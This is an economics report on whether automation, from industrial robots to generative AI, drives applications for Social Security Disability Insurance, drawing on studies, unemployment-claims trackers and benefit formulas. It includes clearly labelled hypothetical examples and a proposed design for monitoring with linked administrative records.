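| Whole period | +0.10 points | −8.2 |

Applications rose in the years when robots were associated with job losses and fell in the years when robots were associated with job gains. The first row matches Di Giacomo and Lerch's finding. The application figures in the first and third rows have no published margins of error, so their exact size is uncertain, but the pattern fits the evidence from earlier shocks.

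The estimated savings also depend on which years are compared. The same arithmetic gives about 21,000 extra applications a year in 2013 compared with 2004, at an expected cost of about $2 billion. For 2016 compared with 2007, it gives about 67,000 fewer applications and a saving of $6.6 billion. The $3.4 billion figure compares 2016 with 2004, and the government did not save that amount in each year between.

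### Robots or the recovery of the car industry?

Car manufacturing received 81 percent of new American robots between 2004 and 2016. The data cover 19 industries, but the design has the statistical power of about two, so it mostly compares car-making areas with the rest of the country. American car production collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered. If car plants were hiring again after 2013, applications could have fallen in those areas even without new robots.

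Altindag and colleagues checked their result in several ways. The estimate was 8.7 fewer applications when they adjusted for the change in each area's share of car jobs, and 8.8 when they allowed areas with more car manufacturing in 1970 to follow their own trend. Between 1994 and 2003, before the period they studied, applications did not rise or fall noticeably faster in places that later gained more robots.

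These checks are useful but not conclusive. A town that lost half its car jobs in 2009 and regained them by 2016 could show almost no change between 2004 and 2016, so adjusting for that change would miss the recovery. The test of earlier trends is also imprecise. Its 95 percent range, from about 8 fewer applications per 100,000 to 14 more, includes a trend as large as the main result. But applications in these areas were not unusually high in 2013 compared with 2007, so there was no obvious surge left over from the recession for a recovery to reverse.

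Chung and Lee's *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (2023) reports a similar reversal in employment between 2005 and 2016. Robots first replaced local jobs and later added to them, mainly because of the car industry. A summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, puts the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot (*Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs*, 2023). Altindag and colleagues' estimate implies only about one extra job per robot over their whole period. The larger figure is hard to attribute to the robot alone, and may partly reflect car plants buying robots and hiring workers at the same time.

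Vu and Yin, by contrast, found that robots reduced employment between 1990 and 2019, and the losses for people with disabilities remained when they left out the 1990s. Their estimates also get 96 percent of their statistical weight from the car industry. Researchers using similar data therefore still disagree about whether robots added jobs after 2010. The earlier losses are better established, since Acemoglu and Restrepo report that their results do not depend on the car industry.

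### Can both studies be right?

Altindag and colleagues point out that total applications can fall even if some displaced workers go onto disability insurance. Suppose robots displace 400 workers in an area and 42 of them apply for disability insurance, while 60 other people don't apply because their work has become safer. Applications fall by 18 overall, although a researcher who followed only the displaced workers would see 42 new ones.

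The different populations explain less of the disagreement than they seem to. They would reconcile the two studies if Di Giacomo and Lerch had followed individual displaced workers, but the thesis version measures the share of all men in an area who are outside the labour force and receive disability benefits. The 60 prevented claims would reduce that share too.

The different years explain more of the disagreement. Lerch's data end in 2014 and come mostly from the years when robots reduced employment, whereas the fall in applications in the other study came almost entirely after 2013.

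Another difference is that Di Giacomo and Lerch count people receiving benefits, many of whom joined the programme years earlier, while Altindag and colleagues count new applications. A man who lost a factory job in 2003 and went onto SSDI could still be receiving benefits in 2014, when few of his neighbours were applying.

Lerch's figures imply about 40 extra disability recipients per 100,000 adults for each robot per 1,000 workers. If 42 percent of applications succeed, 8.2 fewer applications a year mean about 3.4 fewer awards. At that pace, offsetting the extra recipients would take roughly 12 years, unless they left the programme sooner. Robots could therefore have raised the number of people on SSDI and later reduced the number applying.

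### Safer work or more work

Robots may have reduced applications by making work less dangerous, by helping people with health problems keep working, or both. The evidence on injuries is fairly strong. Gihleb and colleagues studied the United States and Germany and found that a typical increase in robot use (one standard deviation) reduced work injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. In the United States, the reduction in injuries saved $1.69 billion a year between 2005 and 2011. El Cheikh Taha, Nunley and colleagues cite this research in *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, an earlier version of the study by Altindag and colleagues.

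Altindag and colleagues cite similar results from other countries. In Italy, robots reduced workplace accidents, especially among men in physically demanding jobs. In South Korea, they reduced claims for workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work, and permanent disabilities fell the most. Covered workers who are injured in South Korea receive compensation more or less automatically, so the fall in claims probably reflects fewer injuries, whereas a fall in SSDI applications could also mean that people had less reason to apply.

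Some effects on health were harmful. In Norwegian factories, robots led to more sick leave, for muscle and joint problems among manual workers and for injuries among the technicians who maintained the machines. American areas with more robots had more deaths from drug overdoses. Robots can harm the health of workers they displace even when they protect the health of those who keep their jobs.

Back injuries and worn joints can take years to develop, so safer work in 2006 might not reduce applications until 2014, which could explain part of the delay. But applications also tracked employment closely, rising when jobs disappeared and falling when they returned, which suggests that the availability of work mattered too. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

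Altindag and colleagues also tested a broader measure of automation, the share of local workers in jobs with many routine tasks, which can include office as well as factory work. An additional percentage point of routine employment in 2005 reduced annual applications by 37 per 100,000 residents by 2016. This result has the same sign as the one for robots, but it is weaker evidence about new technology because the measure reflects which jobs an area had at the start, not which ones employers later automated.

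Research that follows individuals is less reassuring about routine work. El Cheikh Taha and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people who had more routine jobs in 2003 were less likely to be working in 2019 and more likely to have died or be receiving a disability pension, though they may have had worse health from the start. As with robots, an area's total claims may fall while some of the workers whose tasks employers automate end up on disability benefits.

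If AI replaces office tasks, it will not prevent many back injuries, so any reduction in disability claims would have to come mainly from better jobs or from tools that help people with health problems keep working.

### Which health problems made workers vulnerable

Vu and Yin examined how robots affected the employment of people with health limitations, using census surveys that ask about specific difficulties. Between 1993 and 2014, robots reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points among people with disabilities and 3.7 points among people without them. The effects differed much more between types of limitation.

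| Difficulty | Estimated change in employment |
|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing | −5.48 points |
| Walking or climbing stairs | −2.29 points |
| Doing errands alone | −1.81 points |
| Concentrating, remembering or making decisions | −0.87 points, not statistically significant |
| Dressing or bathing | +0.55 points, not statistically significant |

Vu and Yin argue that the effect of robots on people with a given limitation depends on whether those people work in jobs that robots can do, such as operating machines, inspecting products and assembling parts. They also suggest that people who have trouble seeing or hearing may find it harder to retrain or move into service jobs. They did not test these explanations. Another possible explanation is that factory noise damages hearing, so people with hearing loss are more likely than others to be factory workers.

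The sizes of these effects are doubtful. For people without disabilities, the estimate implies that one additional robot per 1,000 workers reduces employment by 2.4 percentage points, about six times what Acemoglu and Restrepo found. Vu and Yin calculate that robots displaced about six million workers, but the country gained only about 180,000 robots in the period, so each would have had to displace more than 30 people. The differences between types of limitation may be more reliable than the totals, because any exaggeration would probably affect all the groups.

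Job losses were not largest among workers with the muscle, bone and mental disorders that are most common on SSDI. Robots had moderate effects on people who had trouble walking and no clear effect on people who had trouble concentrating or remembering. The ranking could differ for AI, which takes over more tasks that involve reading, writing and making decisions.

Workers with disabilities who kept their jobs saw almost no change in pay. For them the main risk was losing work altogether.

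### How Germany adjusted

Robots did not reduce total employment everywhere. Germany uses robots heavily, yet Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no overall loss of jobs in the areas most exposed to them. Factories employed fewer people, but business services employed more.

Vu and Yin write that German manufacturers mostly moved workers to new tasks within the same firm. They credit the country's vocational training and its practice of filling jobs from within. Young people adjusted before they started work. Lerch notes that more of them in exposed areas completed a degree and fewer completed an apprenticeship.

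Workers who move to another job in the same firm don't have to choose between searching for work and applying for disability benefits. Germany's experience therefore suggests that retraining people before they lose their jobs could prevent some disability claims, although the German results cover employment and education, not disability benefits.

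## Since 2022: where workers exposed to AI have gone, and what the data miss

Generative AI mainly affects office work, whereas robots and Chinese imports mainly affected factories. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, older workers in occupations exposed to AI have become somewhat more likely to stop working, and employers have hired fewer young people for those jobs. The evidence so far comes from household surveys, unemployment claims and payrolls, none of which clearly shows whether someone has moved onto SSDI.

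### How researchers measure exposure to AI

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is being used to do. A widely used measure of potential exposure counts the tasks a worker could finish in half the usual time or less with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The AI company Anthropic measures observed exposure by counting how often people use its Claude models for an occupation's tasks. The observed measure is closer to what happens at work, but Claude's users are concentrated in technology jobs.

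Neither score measures job loss. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, the firm may cut staff, or it may lower its prices and take on more clients. Researchers therefore compare what happened to workers in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations.

### Older workers since ChatGPT's launch

In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) studied workers aged 55 and over, the age group that the vocational rules favour most. He used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Interviewers contact each household monthly for four months, stop for eight, and return for four more. Sanzenbacher checked whether people who had a job in their fourth month of interviews were still working in their last, a year later.

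He scored each person's occupation from 0 to 100 with a Tufts University index that combines potential exposure to language models with two other measures of what AI can do. Computer programmers score 97 and orderlies 4. His data cover people with a job at some point between January 2014 and April 2025. He left out people whose second interview fell in the worst of the pandemic or whose year included the launch of ChatGPT.

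Even before the launch, workers in exposed jobs had more education, higher pay and longer careers. Sanzenbacher adjusted for these differences and estimated how much the link between exposure and leaving work changed after the launch. The table shows the change for each additional 18 points of exposure (one standard deviation).

| Situation a year later | Change after ChatGPT's launch | Statistically significant |
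|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | +0.50 points | Yes |
| Unemployed and looking for work | +0.28 points | Yes |
| Out of the labour force | +0.28 points | No |
| Retired (part of the row above) | +0.02 points | No |

The rises in unemployment and labour-force exit are the same size, but the rise in exit is less certain, probably because older people leave the labour force for many other reasons. The study doesn't establish whether exposed workers are leaving the labour force or staying in it.

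People who apply for SSDI and stop looking for work would be in the third row. Retirement accounts for almost none of the estimated rise in that row. If the rise is real, most of it came from people who gave another reason for not looking, such as disability or caring for a relative. Sanzenbacher did not estimate disability separately. The estimate implies 28 extra exits per 10,000 workers. Lerch found that 10.5 percent of men who left the labour force because of robots went onto disability benefits. If the same share applied here, that would be about three people in 10,000, which a survey could hardly detect.

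The predicted chance of being out of work a year later rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers, from 9.9 to 12.1 percent for accountants, and only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters. Older programmers were therefore still less likely than painters to stop working.

Other causes may explain part of the rise. Sanzenbacher notes that federal cuts to research spending could have hit exposed jobs especially hard, while hiring by new AI companies could be masking some of AI's effect. A single year is also too short to show where people end up, since someone looking for work at the second interview may apply for SSDI six months later.

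Payroll records show little sign of job losses among experienced workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. This is compatible with Sanzenbacher's result, because a rise of half a percentage point in the yearly chance of leaving work would hardly show in payroll totals, especially if employers replaced some of those who left.

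### Unemployment claims in California

California is the first state to track unemployment claims by exposure to AI. People who apply for UI there choose their last occupation from a list. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, part of the University of California, give each occupation a score for exposure to AI. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service representatives, count as highly exposed.

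The latest update of California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows no surge in unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. In the three months to October 2026, workers in these occupations filed about 49,800 new claims a month by the potential measure of exposure, down 1.3 percent from the previous three-month average, and about 64,500 by the observed measure, down 2 percent. Both changes are within the normal range.

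*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found that occupations highly exposed to AI accounted for 30.3 percent of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 percent from 2017 to 2019. It found no statistically significant increase. The figures still show that many exposed workers claim unemployment insurance, despite a common belief that well-educated people rarely do.

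Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50 percent and remained elevated.

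The rise came too early for AI to be a likely explanation for most of it. Claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's launch, when few employers had reorganised work around it and technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people claiming UI began to rise several months before the launch. Claims in the information sector have since returned to their earlier level, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss*. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic hiring boom explains fewer of the claims in 2025 and 2026, but they can't attribute those claims to AI without knowing which employers adopted it.

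To test whether unemployment insurance (UI) claims would reveal layoffs caused by AI, researchers examined six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims from former employees jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among workers highly exposed to AI. About 58 percent of the people laid off claimed UI within ten weeks. The other 42 percent may have found work quickly, retired, gone without benefits or applied for other benefits, but UI records alone can't show which.

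New claims also don't show what happens after someone starts receiving UI. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project will examine whether exposed workers draw UI as often and for as long as others, but it has not yet published results.

### Jobs that employers never filled

Reduced hiring may account for more of the change than layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the job market, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its earlier growth (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off.

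The size of the gap depends on the earlier period used to project growth. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a larger figure, and the economist Gad Levanon gives an even larger one in *Three Million Missing Jobs*.

| Estimate | Earlier growth used | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million |
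| Axios | 2010 to 2019 | 2.3 million |
| Levanon | 2015 to 2019 | About 3 million |

The first period includes the Great Recession, so it gives slower expected growth and a smaller gap. The estimates also cover somewhat different groups of jobs. Over seven years, changing the assumed annual growth rate by half a percentage point changes the expected number by about 1.1 million in a workforce of 32 million.

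The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Levanon doubts that technology companies' earlier overhiring explains much, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of his gap. He also argues that the gap would be shrinking if its cause were temporary, but it was still growing in early 2026. That is evidence of a lasting change in office hiring, but not specifically of AI. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that human resources executives do describe AI's effects mainly as merged roles and avoided hiring.

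Young people have felt the slowdown most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. In September 2025, people with a four-year degree made up a record 25 percent of the unemployed, according to Bloomberg Government's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025). This is partly because more of the workforce now has a degree, but graduates' unemployment rate had also risen by half a percentage point in a year, to 2.8 percent, while other groups saw little or no increase.

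Graduates who never get a first job don't appear in UI records as layoffs, and they usually have no disability. Slow hiring could raise SSDI applications even without more layoffs, because older workers who lose their jobs would find fewer vacancies.

### How few unemployed people claim UI

Munis's *AI job disruption is here* cites federal survey figures showing that nearly 75 percent of unemployed people in 2022 did not apply for UI. Of those who did not apply, 55 percent thought they were ineligible and 17 percent expected to find a job soon. Only about 55 percent of applicants received benefits, which implies that UI reached about one in seven unemployed people.

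That low figure is consistent with the 58 percent who claimed after the six layoffs in California. Staff at a large company usually qualify, but the unemployed also include people who quit, recent graduates and parents returning to work, most of whom don't. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor whom Munis interviewed, also found that people with more education and higher earnings are more likely to apply.

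UI claims track mass layoffs at large firms better than they track lost work among freelancers, temporary staff or people whose employers got them to leave without laying them off. A freelance translator who loses her clients to AI normally can't claim UI, but she may still be insured for SSDI if she paid Social Security taxes on her earnings.

### More people claiming retirement benefits early

Some displaced workers may claim Social Security retirement benefits instead of disability benefits. Americans had been retiring and claiming later for years, but Span (2026) reports in *What's Behind a Recent Spike in Early Social Security Claims?* that hundreds of thousands more people than usual applied for retirement benefits in 2025.

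Experts Span consulted point to the turmoil at the Social Security Administration, which may have led people to claim before anything happened to their benefits. Other possible explanations are that unusually large numbers of baby boomers were reaching their mid-sixties, and that a law signed in January 2025 gave more people a reason to claim by raising benefits for some retired public employees. Job loss has always pushed some people to claim early. Span describes a museum exhibit designer who lost his job in 2022, lived on UI and savings, and then claimed at 64, which cost him about $5,000 a year.

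There is little sign that AI caused the surge. Sanzenbacher found almost no additional retirement among exposed workers, in data that run into 2026. But people can claim benefits without retiring. Span describes a hospital technologist who claimed early and still works one day a week, so a household survey would count her as employed.

An initial increase in early retirement claims may also include people who later move onto disability benefits, because a person can take a reduced retirement benefit from age 62 while applying for SSDI.

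### What each series would miss

A hypothetical 57-year-old insurance claims processor in Sacramento has arthritis in her hands. Her employer automates most of her work and lays her off on 31 January 2025. She claims UI in February and exhausts it in August. She then stops looking for work and applies for SSDI in mid-September, about 7.6 months (the median delay) after the date she gives for the start of her disability.

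| Series | How she appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New UI claims | One claim from a highly exposed occupation, in February | Everything after February |
| Unemployment rate | Unemployed until August, then not counted | Her move out of the labour force |
| Household survey | Not looking for work because of disability, or possibly retired | Whether she has applied for benefits |
| SSDI applications | One application, in September | Her occupation and the reason she lost her job |

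If a laid-off worker claims UI and later moves to SSDI, UI claims data record her layoff but not the move. If she applies for SSDI without first claiming UI, the data miss her entirely. This seems to be common, since few new SSDI recipients had recently drawn UI.

The unemployment rate can stay almost flat when displaced workers stop looking for work. In a labour force of 1,000 people with 40 unemployed, the rate is 4 percent. If ten more people lose their jobs and look for work, it rises to 5 percent. If those ten instead stop looking, the rate is 40 out of 990, which is still about 4 percent. Autor and Duggan estimated that SSDI had lowered the measured rate by half a percentage point in this way after 1984.

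The household survey separates people who say they are disabled from people who say they are retired, but a 63-year-old waiting for an SSDI decision could reasonably give either answer. The survey also follows addresses rather than people, so it loses anyone who moves after a layoff.

SSDI applications are the most direct measure, but the public totals don't include occupation. The agency collects applicants' work histories because examiners need them at step 4 of the disability evaluation. But examiners don't have to classify past jobs for claims that end earlier, so counting only the classified cases would leave out many people with the mildest and most severe conditions.

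The national total of disability applications is also too large to reveal a moderate AI effect. At the Great Recession's rate of about 35 applications for every 1,000 people unemployed for a year, about 1.7 million more people would have to be unemployed for a year to raise the 2025 total of 1.93 million by 3 percent. Half-yearly totals moved by 3 to 4 percent in both directions in 2025 without a recession.

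### Delays and changes in access

Disability awards are of little use as an early warning because even a large effect would appear in them late. Someone whose disability begins with a layoff in October 2026 would apply in June 2027 if they waited the median time. If the first decision then took 209 days, the average in late 2025, it would come in January 2028, and an appeal could take another year or more.

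Some disability applications would come sooner, as most of the extra ones did in the Great Recession, when unemployment rose quickly. Applications could be more spread out if employers reduce their office staff gradually and displaced workers first use up severance pay, unemployment insurance and savings.

Researchers could also mistake changes at the Social Security Administration for changes in the job market. Staff cuts and the move to online service probably deter less-educated applicants most, while workers in exposed occupations tend to have more education and be comfortable with computers. If access gets worse, applications from less exposed workers could fall while those from exposed workers hold steady, which would raise the exposed share of applications even if AI had displaced nobody.

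### A workable monitoring design

Detecting a move from exposed jobs to SSDI requires records that follow the same people through work, UI and disability benefits. Much of this system already exists in separate places. California has UI claims with occupations, and the Social Security records that Deshpande and colleagues used combine earnings with disability applications and decisions. Linking the two kinds of record would involve five steps:

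1. Record each person's occupation before the job loss. UI claims supply it for people who file. The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, could supply it for a sample of everyone else. An occupation from before AI spread widely is best, so that a copywriter who has since moved to a warehouse still counts as a copywriter.

2. Attach exposure scores, using both the potential and the observed measure. The scores used for the main comparison should stay fixed, because otherwise an occupation could move into the exposed group just because its workers started using AI.

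3. Add quarterly earnings from state wage records. These show when pay from an employer stops and whether pay from another begins. If many people at one employer lose their pay in the same quarter, the cause is probably a layoff rather than individual illness.

4. Add UI payments and applications for SSDI, SSI and retirement benefits. The SSDI records should include the filing date, the date the disability began, the decision and the step at which the examiner made it.

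5. Follow everyone for at least three years, including people who never claim UI, and compare exposed workers with less exposed workers of the same age, education and area.

The table shows how the comparison would work, with invented numbers.

| Group | Layoffs per 10,000 workers | Share of those laid off who apply for SSDI | Applications per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed, before AI | 300 | 4% | 12 |
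| Highly exposed, after AI | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Less exposed, before AI | 600 | 4% | 24 |
| Less exposed, after AI | 625 | 4% | 25 |

Applications per 10,000 workers rise by eight among exposed workers and by one among less exposed workers, so the estimated effect of exposure is seven per 10,000. Less exposed workers still apply more often after AI, so comparing only those levels would make exposure appear to reduce applications.

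In the linked records, four of the eight extra applications among exposed workers come from having 100 more layoffs at the old application rate. Three come from the higher rate among the original 300, and one comes from the two changes together. A higher application rate would suggest that other jobs had become harder to find, or that employers were laying off people in worse health.

Linked records could show changes too small to see in national totals. California's highly exposed occupations produce about 600,000 new UI claims a year. If each claim came from a different person and 3.5 percent of those people applied for SSDI, they would file 21,000 applications. A rise to 4 percent would add 3,000. That increase is about 20 times the variation expected by chance in a group of this size, but less than 0.2 percent of all SSDI applications nationwide.

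Researchers could reduce the problem of changing access by comparing workers more and less exposed to AI who have similar education and depend on the same Social Security field office in the same month, so that a closure or staff shortage would affect both groups. They should also check whether people applied online, by phone or in person, because office workers could still find it easier to apply online.

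The main obstacle is probably administrative. States hold unemployment insurance and wage records, the Social Security Administration holds disability records, and the Census Bureau holds survey responses. Each has its own confidentiality rules, so researchers would need agreements with all of them. They could still publish monthly totals by exposure group and withhold very small counts, as California already does.

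### What pattern would indicate an AI effect

A rise in applications from exposed workers would not be enough, because several other causes could produce one.

| Pattern | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Applications rise by similar amounts in exposed and unexposed occupations | A weaker economy or easier access to SSDI |
| Applications rise mainly among technology workers laid off in 2022 and 2023, then fade | The end of the pandemic hiring boom |
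| Awards rise but applications do not | Faster decisions or looser screening |
| The exposed share rises only because other applications fall | Worse access for less-educated applicants |
| Applications rise after job losses in many exposed occupations, and most at employers that adopted AI | Displacement by AI |

For the last pattern to be convincing, exposed and less exposed workers should have followed similar trends before 2022. Pay should stop before applications rise, and the increase should remain when researchers leave out technology companies and the Bay Area. It should also be larger where observed use of AI is higher. The most informative test would compare employers in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, since they face similar interest rates and demand. The Census Bureau's surveys of businesses' AI use could provide the adoption dates.

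If exposed workers instead lost more jobs, stayed on UI longer and took lower-paid work, with no increase in SSDI applications, that would suggest they were displaced but did not turn to disability insurance. Researchers could begin a first test now with existing records, because the Californians who claimed UI at the July 2023 peak have had more than three years to apply for SSDI.

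## Would workers displaced by AI qualify and apply?

Most workers displaced by AI would probably not apply for disability insurance. The office workers most likely to qualify are clerical workers over 50. For every million of them displaced, a rough estimate is 20,000 to 95,000 applications and 7,000 to 58,000 awards. For every million young graduates displaced, the estimate is fewer than 3,000 awards. Nobody appears to have followed workers displaced by AI into the disability system, so these figures combine results from earlier shocks with assumptions.

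### From a million lost jobs to disability awards

The estimate multiplies the number of people displaced by the share who get past each stage on the way to SSDI:

SSDI awards = workers displaced × share with insured status × share of those with a work-limiting condition × share of those who apply × share of applicants approved

A work-limiting condition is a health problem that restricts the kind or amount of work a person can do. The table applies the formula to one million displaced workers in three scenarios. The young graduates are in their twenties and lose early office jobs. The clerical workers are over 50. The broad shock affects workers of all ages, including those in manual jobs such as driving and warehouse work.

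| | Young graduates | Clerical workers over 50 | Broad shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 50–80% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| With a work-limiting condition | 3–5% | 10–20% | 8–15% |
| Share of those who apply | 10–30% | 25–50% | 25–40% |
| Share of applicants approved | 12–23% | 35–61% | 35–42% |
| **Applications** | 1,500–12,000 | 20,000–95,000 | 16,000–54,000 |
| **Awards** | 200–2,800 | 7,000–58,000 | 5,600–23,000 |

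At the low end of the clerical scenario, 800,000 of the million workers are insured for disability benefits. Of those, 80,000 have a work-limiting condition, 20,000 apply and 7,000 receive benefits.

The inputs come from these sources:

- **Insured status:** Autor and Duggan reported in 2006 that SSDI covered more than 80 percent of non-elderly adults. The higher figures are assumptions for people with steady jobs, and the 50 percent is an assumption for graduates who have worked only briefly.
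- **Work-limiting conditions:** These shares are assumptions. They are higher for older people and manual workers, who tend to have more health problems.
- **Applications:** These shares are also assumptions, checked below against the Great Recession.
- **Approvals:** The 12, 23 and 61 percent are the rates that Maestas and colleagues found for the Great Recession's extra applicants in different age groups, and 42 percent is their overall rate. The 35 percent is the initial approval rate for all SSDI applicants, from the Congressional Research Service.

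The bottom of each range uses the low value of every input and the top uses the high value, so the true figure is more likely to lie somewhere in the middle. The top of the clerical range is about eight times the bottom, and the two inputs that nobody has measured account for a factor of four. Records that link occupations to disability claims would narrow the range.

The estimate also includes people who would have applied for SSDI anyway. Nationally, insured workers file about 12 applications per 1,000 workers each year, so the number of additional applications is smaller than the table shows. For young graduates, it could be close to zero.

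Far more displaced workers would claim unemployment insurance (UI) than would apply for SSDI. After the six mass layoffs in California that employers blamed on AI, 58 percent of the workers claimed UI within ten weeks. At that rate, a million layoffs would bring 580,000 UI claims, about six times the highest estimate of SSDI applications in the table. Young graduates could be an exception, because many have worked too little recently to qualify for UI either.

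### Checking the estimate against earlier shocks

Studies of earlier shocks give higher or lower rates depending on what they count.

| Shock | What the study counted | Number | For every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | Extra SSDI applications | 35 | People unemployed for a year |
| Great Recession | Extra SSDI awards | 14 or 15 | People unemployed for a year |
| Robots, 1993 to 2014 | Extra people on disability benefits | About 70 | Jobs lost locally |
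| Chinese imports | Extra people on SSDI | About 100 | Fewer people in work locally |

The robot figure combines two studies. Lerch's results imply 42 more people on disability benefits for every 100 robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that 100 robots eliminated about 600 local jobs.

At the Great Recession rate, the number of extra disability applications depends as much on how long people are out of work as on how many lose their jobs. A million displaced workers would file about 17,500 extra applications if each were unemployed for six months, and 70,000 if each were unemployed for two years. The first figure is near the bottom of the range for a broad shock, and the second is above the top.

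The rates for robots and imports look much higher because they count new disability recipients against the net fall in employment, which leaves out displaced workers who found other jobs. If a million layoffs left 250,000 fewer people in work, the robot rate would mean 17,500 more people on disability benefits, which is within the range for a broad shock. Robots also displaced mainly men in physical jobs. Altindag and colleagues found that disability applications fell in places with more robots once employment there recovered.

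We can also check the clerical scenario against the recession figures. Each extra percentage point of unemployment, or 1.54 million people, led to about 28,900 extra applications a year from people aged 50 to 64. If a fifth of the extra unemployed were in that age group, about 94 in every 1,000 of them applied, close to the 95 in every 1,000 at the top of the clerical range. Clerical workers may be healthier than the average unemployed person over 50, which would lower their application rate, but a job lost to AI is less likely to come back than one lost in a recession, which could raise it.

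### A clerk and a programmer

Disability benefits replace a larger share of a clerk's pay than of a programmer's. The table applies the 2026 SSDI formula to a clerk earning $35,000 a year and a programmer earning $120,000, assuming their career-average earnings equal their current pay. The UI figures are for a hypothetical state that replaces half of a worker's pay, up to $600 a week.

| | Clerk | Programmer |
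|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $2,917 | $10,000 |
| SSDI per month | $1,679 | $3,563 |
| SSDI replacement rate | 58% | 36% |
| UI per month | $1,456 | $2,600 |
| UI replacement rate | 50% | 26% |
| Total UI over 26 weeks | $8,736 | $15,600 |

SSDI pays both workers more per month than UI does, and for much longer. It would replace only 33 percent of current pay for a programmer whose pay rose quickly and averaged $8,000 a month over their career.

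Whether the clerk or the programmer would gain by applying for disability benefits depends on the jobs they could get instead. Suppose each has a health problem and a 50 percent chance of winning benefits, and a new job would pay 80 percent of the old wage. Counting only money and ignoring the wait, the clerk does better by applying if the chance of finding a job is below 36 percent, and the programmer does better if it is below 22 percent.

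The comparison reverses if AI reduces the value of the programmer's skills. If the best job available pays $50,000 a year, the programmer's cut-off rises to 43 percent, higher than the clerk's. SSDI benefits depend on past earnings, so they would replace 86 percent of the new pay. High earners usually have little reason to want SSDI, but those with serious health problems would have a strong reason if pay for their work fell sharply and stayed low.

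### Why office workers may be less likely to get benefits

Workers in jobs more exposed to AI tend to have more education and higher pay. Among workers aged 55 and over, Sanzenbacher found that 51 percent of those in the more exposed half of jobs had a bachelor's degree, compared with 27 percent in the less exposed half. Average weekly pay was $1,410 in the more exposed half and $869 in the less exposed half. Higher pay usually means more savings, which let people search for work longer, and more education gives them more kinds of work to try. These averages describe programmers better than clerks, who also work in exposed jobs but earn much less.

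Estimates from factory towns may therefore not apply well to office workers. Jacobs (2023) notes that retirement, disability and saving patterns differ across occupations, and expects blue-collar and white-collar workers to respond differently to changes in Social Security.

The disability rules create a further obstacle. At step 4, the examiner asks whether the applicant can still do a recent job, regardless of whether that job still exists in significant numbers. Under the rules, a programmer with a bad back who can sit and type all day can still do programming work, even if AI has taken over nearly all of it. The examiner therefore denies the claim at step 4 without considering whether the programmer could do other jobs.

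Waiting until a past job no longer counts would rarely help displaced workers qualify, because jobs count for five years and insured status lasts only about that long after someone stops working. Before June 2024, the Social Security Administration looked back 15 years. The shorter period helps people who left a desk job more than five years ago and moved to physical work, because the agency can no longer deny them on the ground that they could still do the desk job.

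Transferable skills from office work can also lead to a denial at step 5, even after 55. The hypothetical claims processor in Sacramento, who is 57 and has arthritis in her hands, would be denied at step 4 if the examiner thinks she can still type enough to process claims. Otherwise, she could be denied at step 5 if her knowledge of insurance and record-keeping would be useful in a job that involves less typing. A warehouse packer of the same age with no transferable skills could not be denied for that second reason.

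### Early retirement instead of disability insurance

From age 62, displaced workers can claim a Social Security retirement benefit without medical evidence, a long wait or the risk of denial, but their benefit is permanently smaller. The clerk would get about $1,175 a month at 62, compared with $1,679 from SSDI, and the programmer about $2,494 instead of $3,563. For the clerk, the difference adds up to about $30,000 by age 67.

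Some people may take early retirement without applying for SSDI because they do not know that they could qualify. *Failing His Trucking Medical Exam at 61* (Terzo, 2026) describes a trucker who assumes that his $600,000 in savings disqualifies him. He has confused SSDI with SSI, which limits savings. He claims retirement benefits at 62 and takes a 30 percent cut, although SSDI has no savings limit and could pay his full $2,900 a month. Office workers with retirement accounts could easily make the same mistake.

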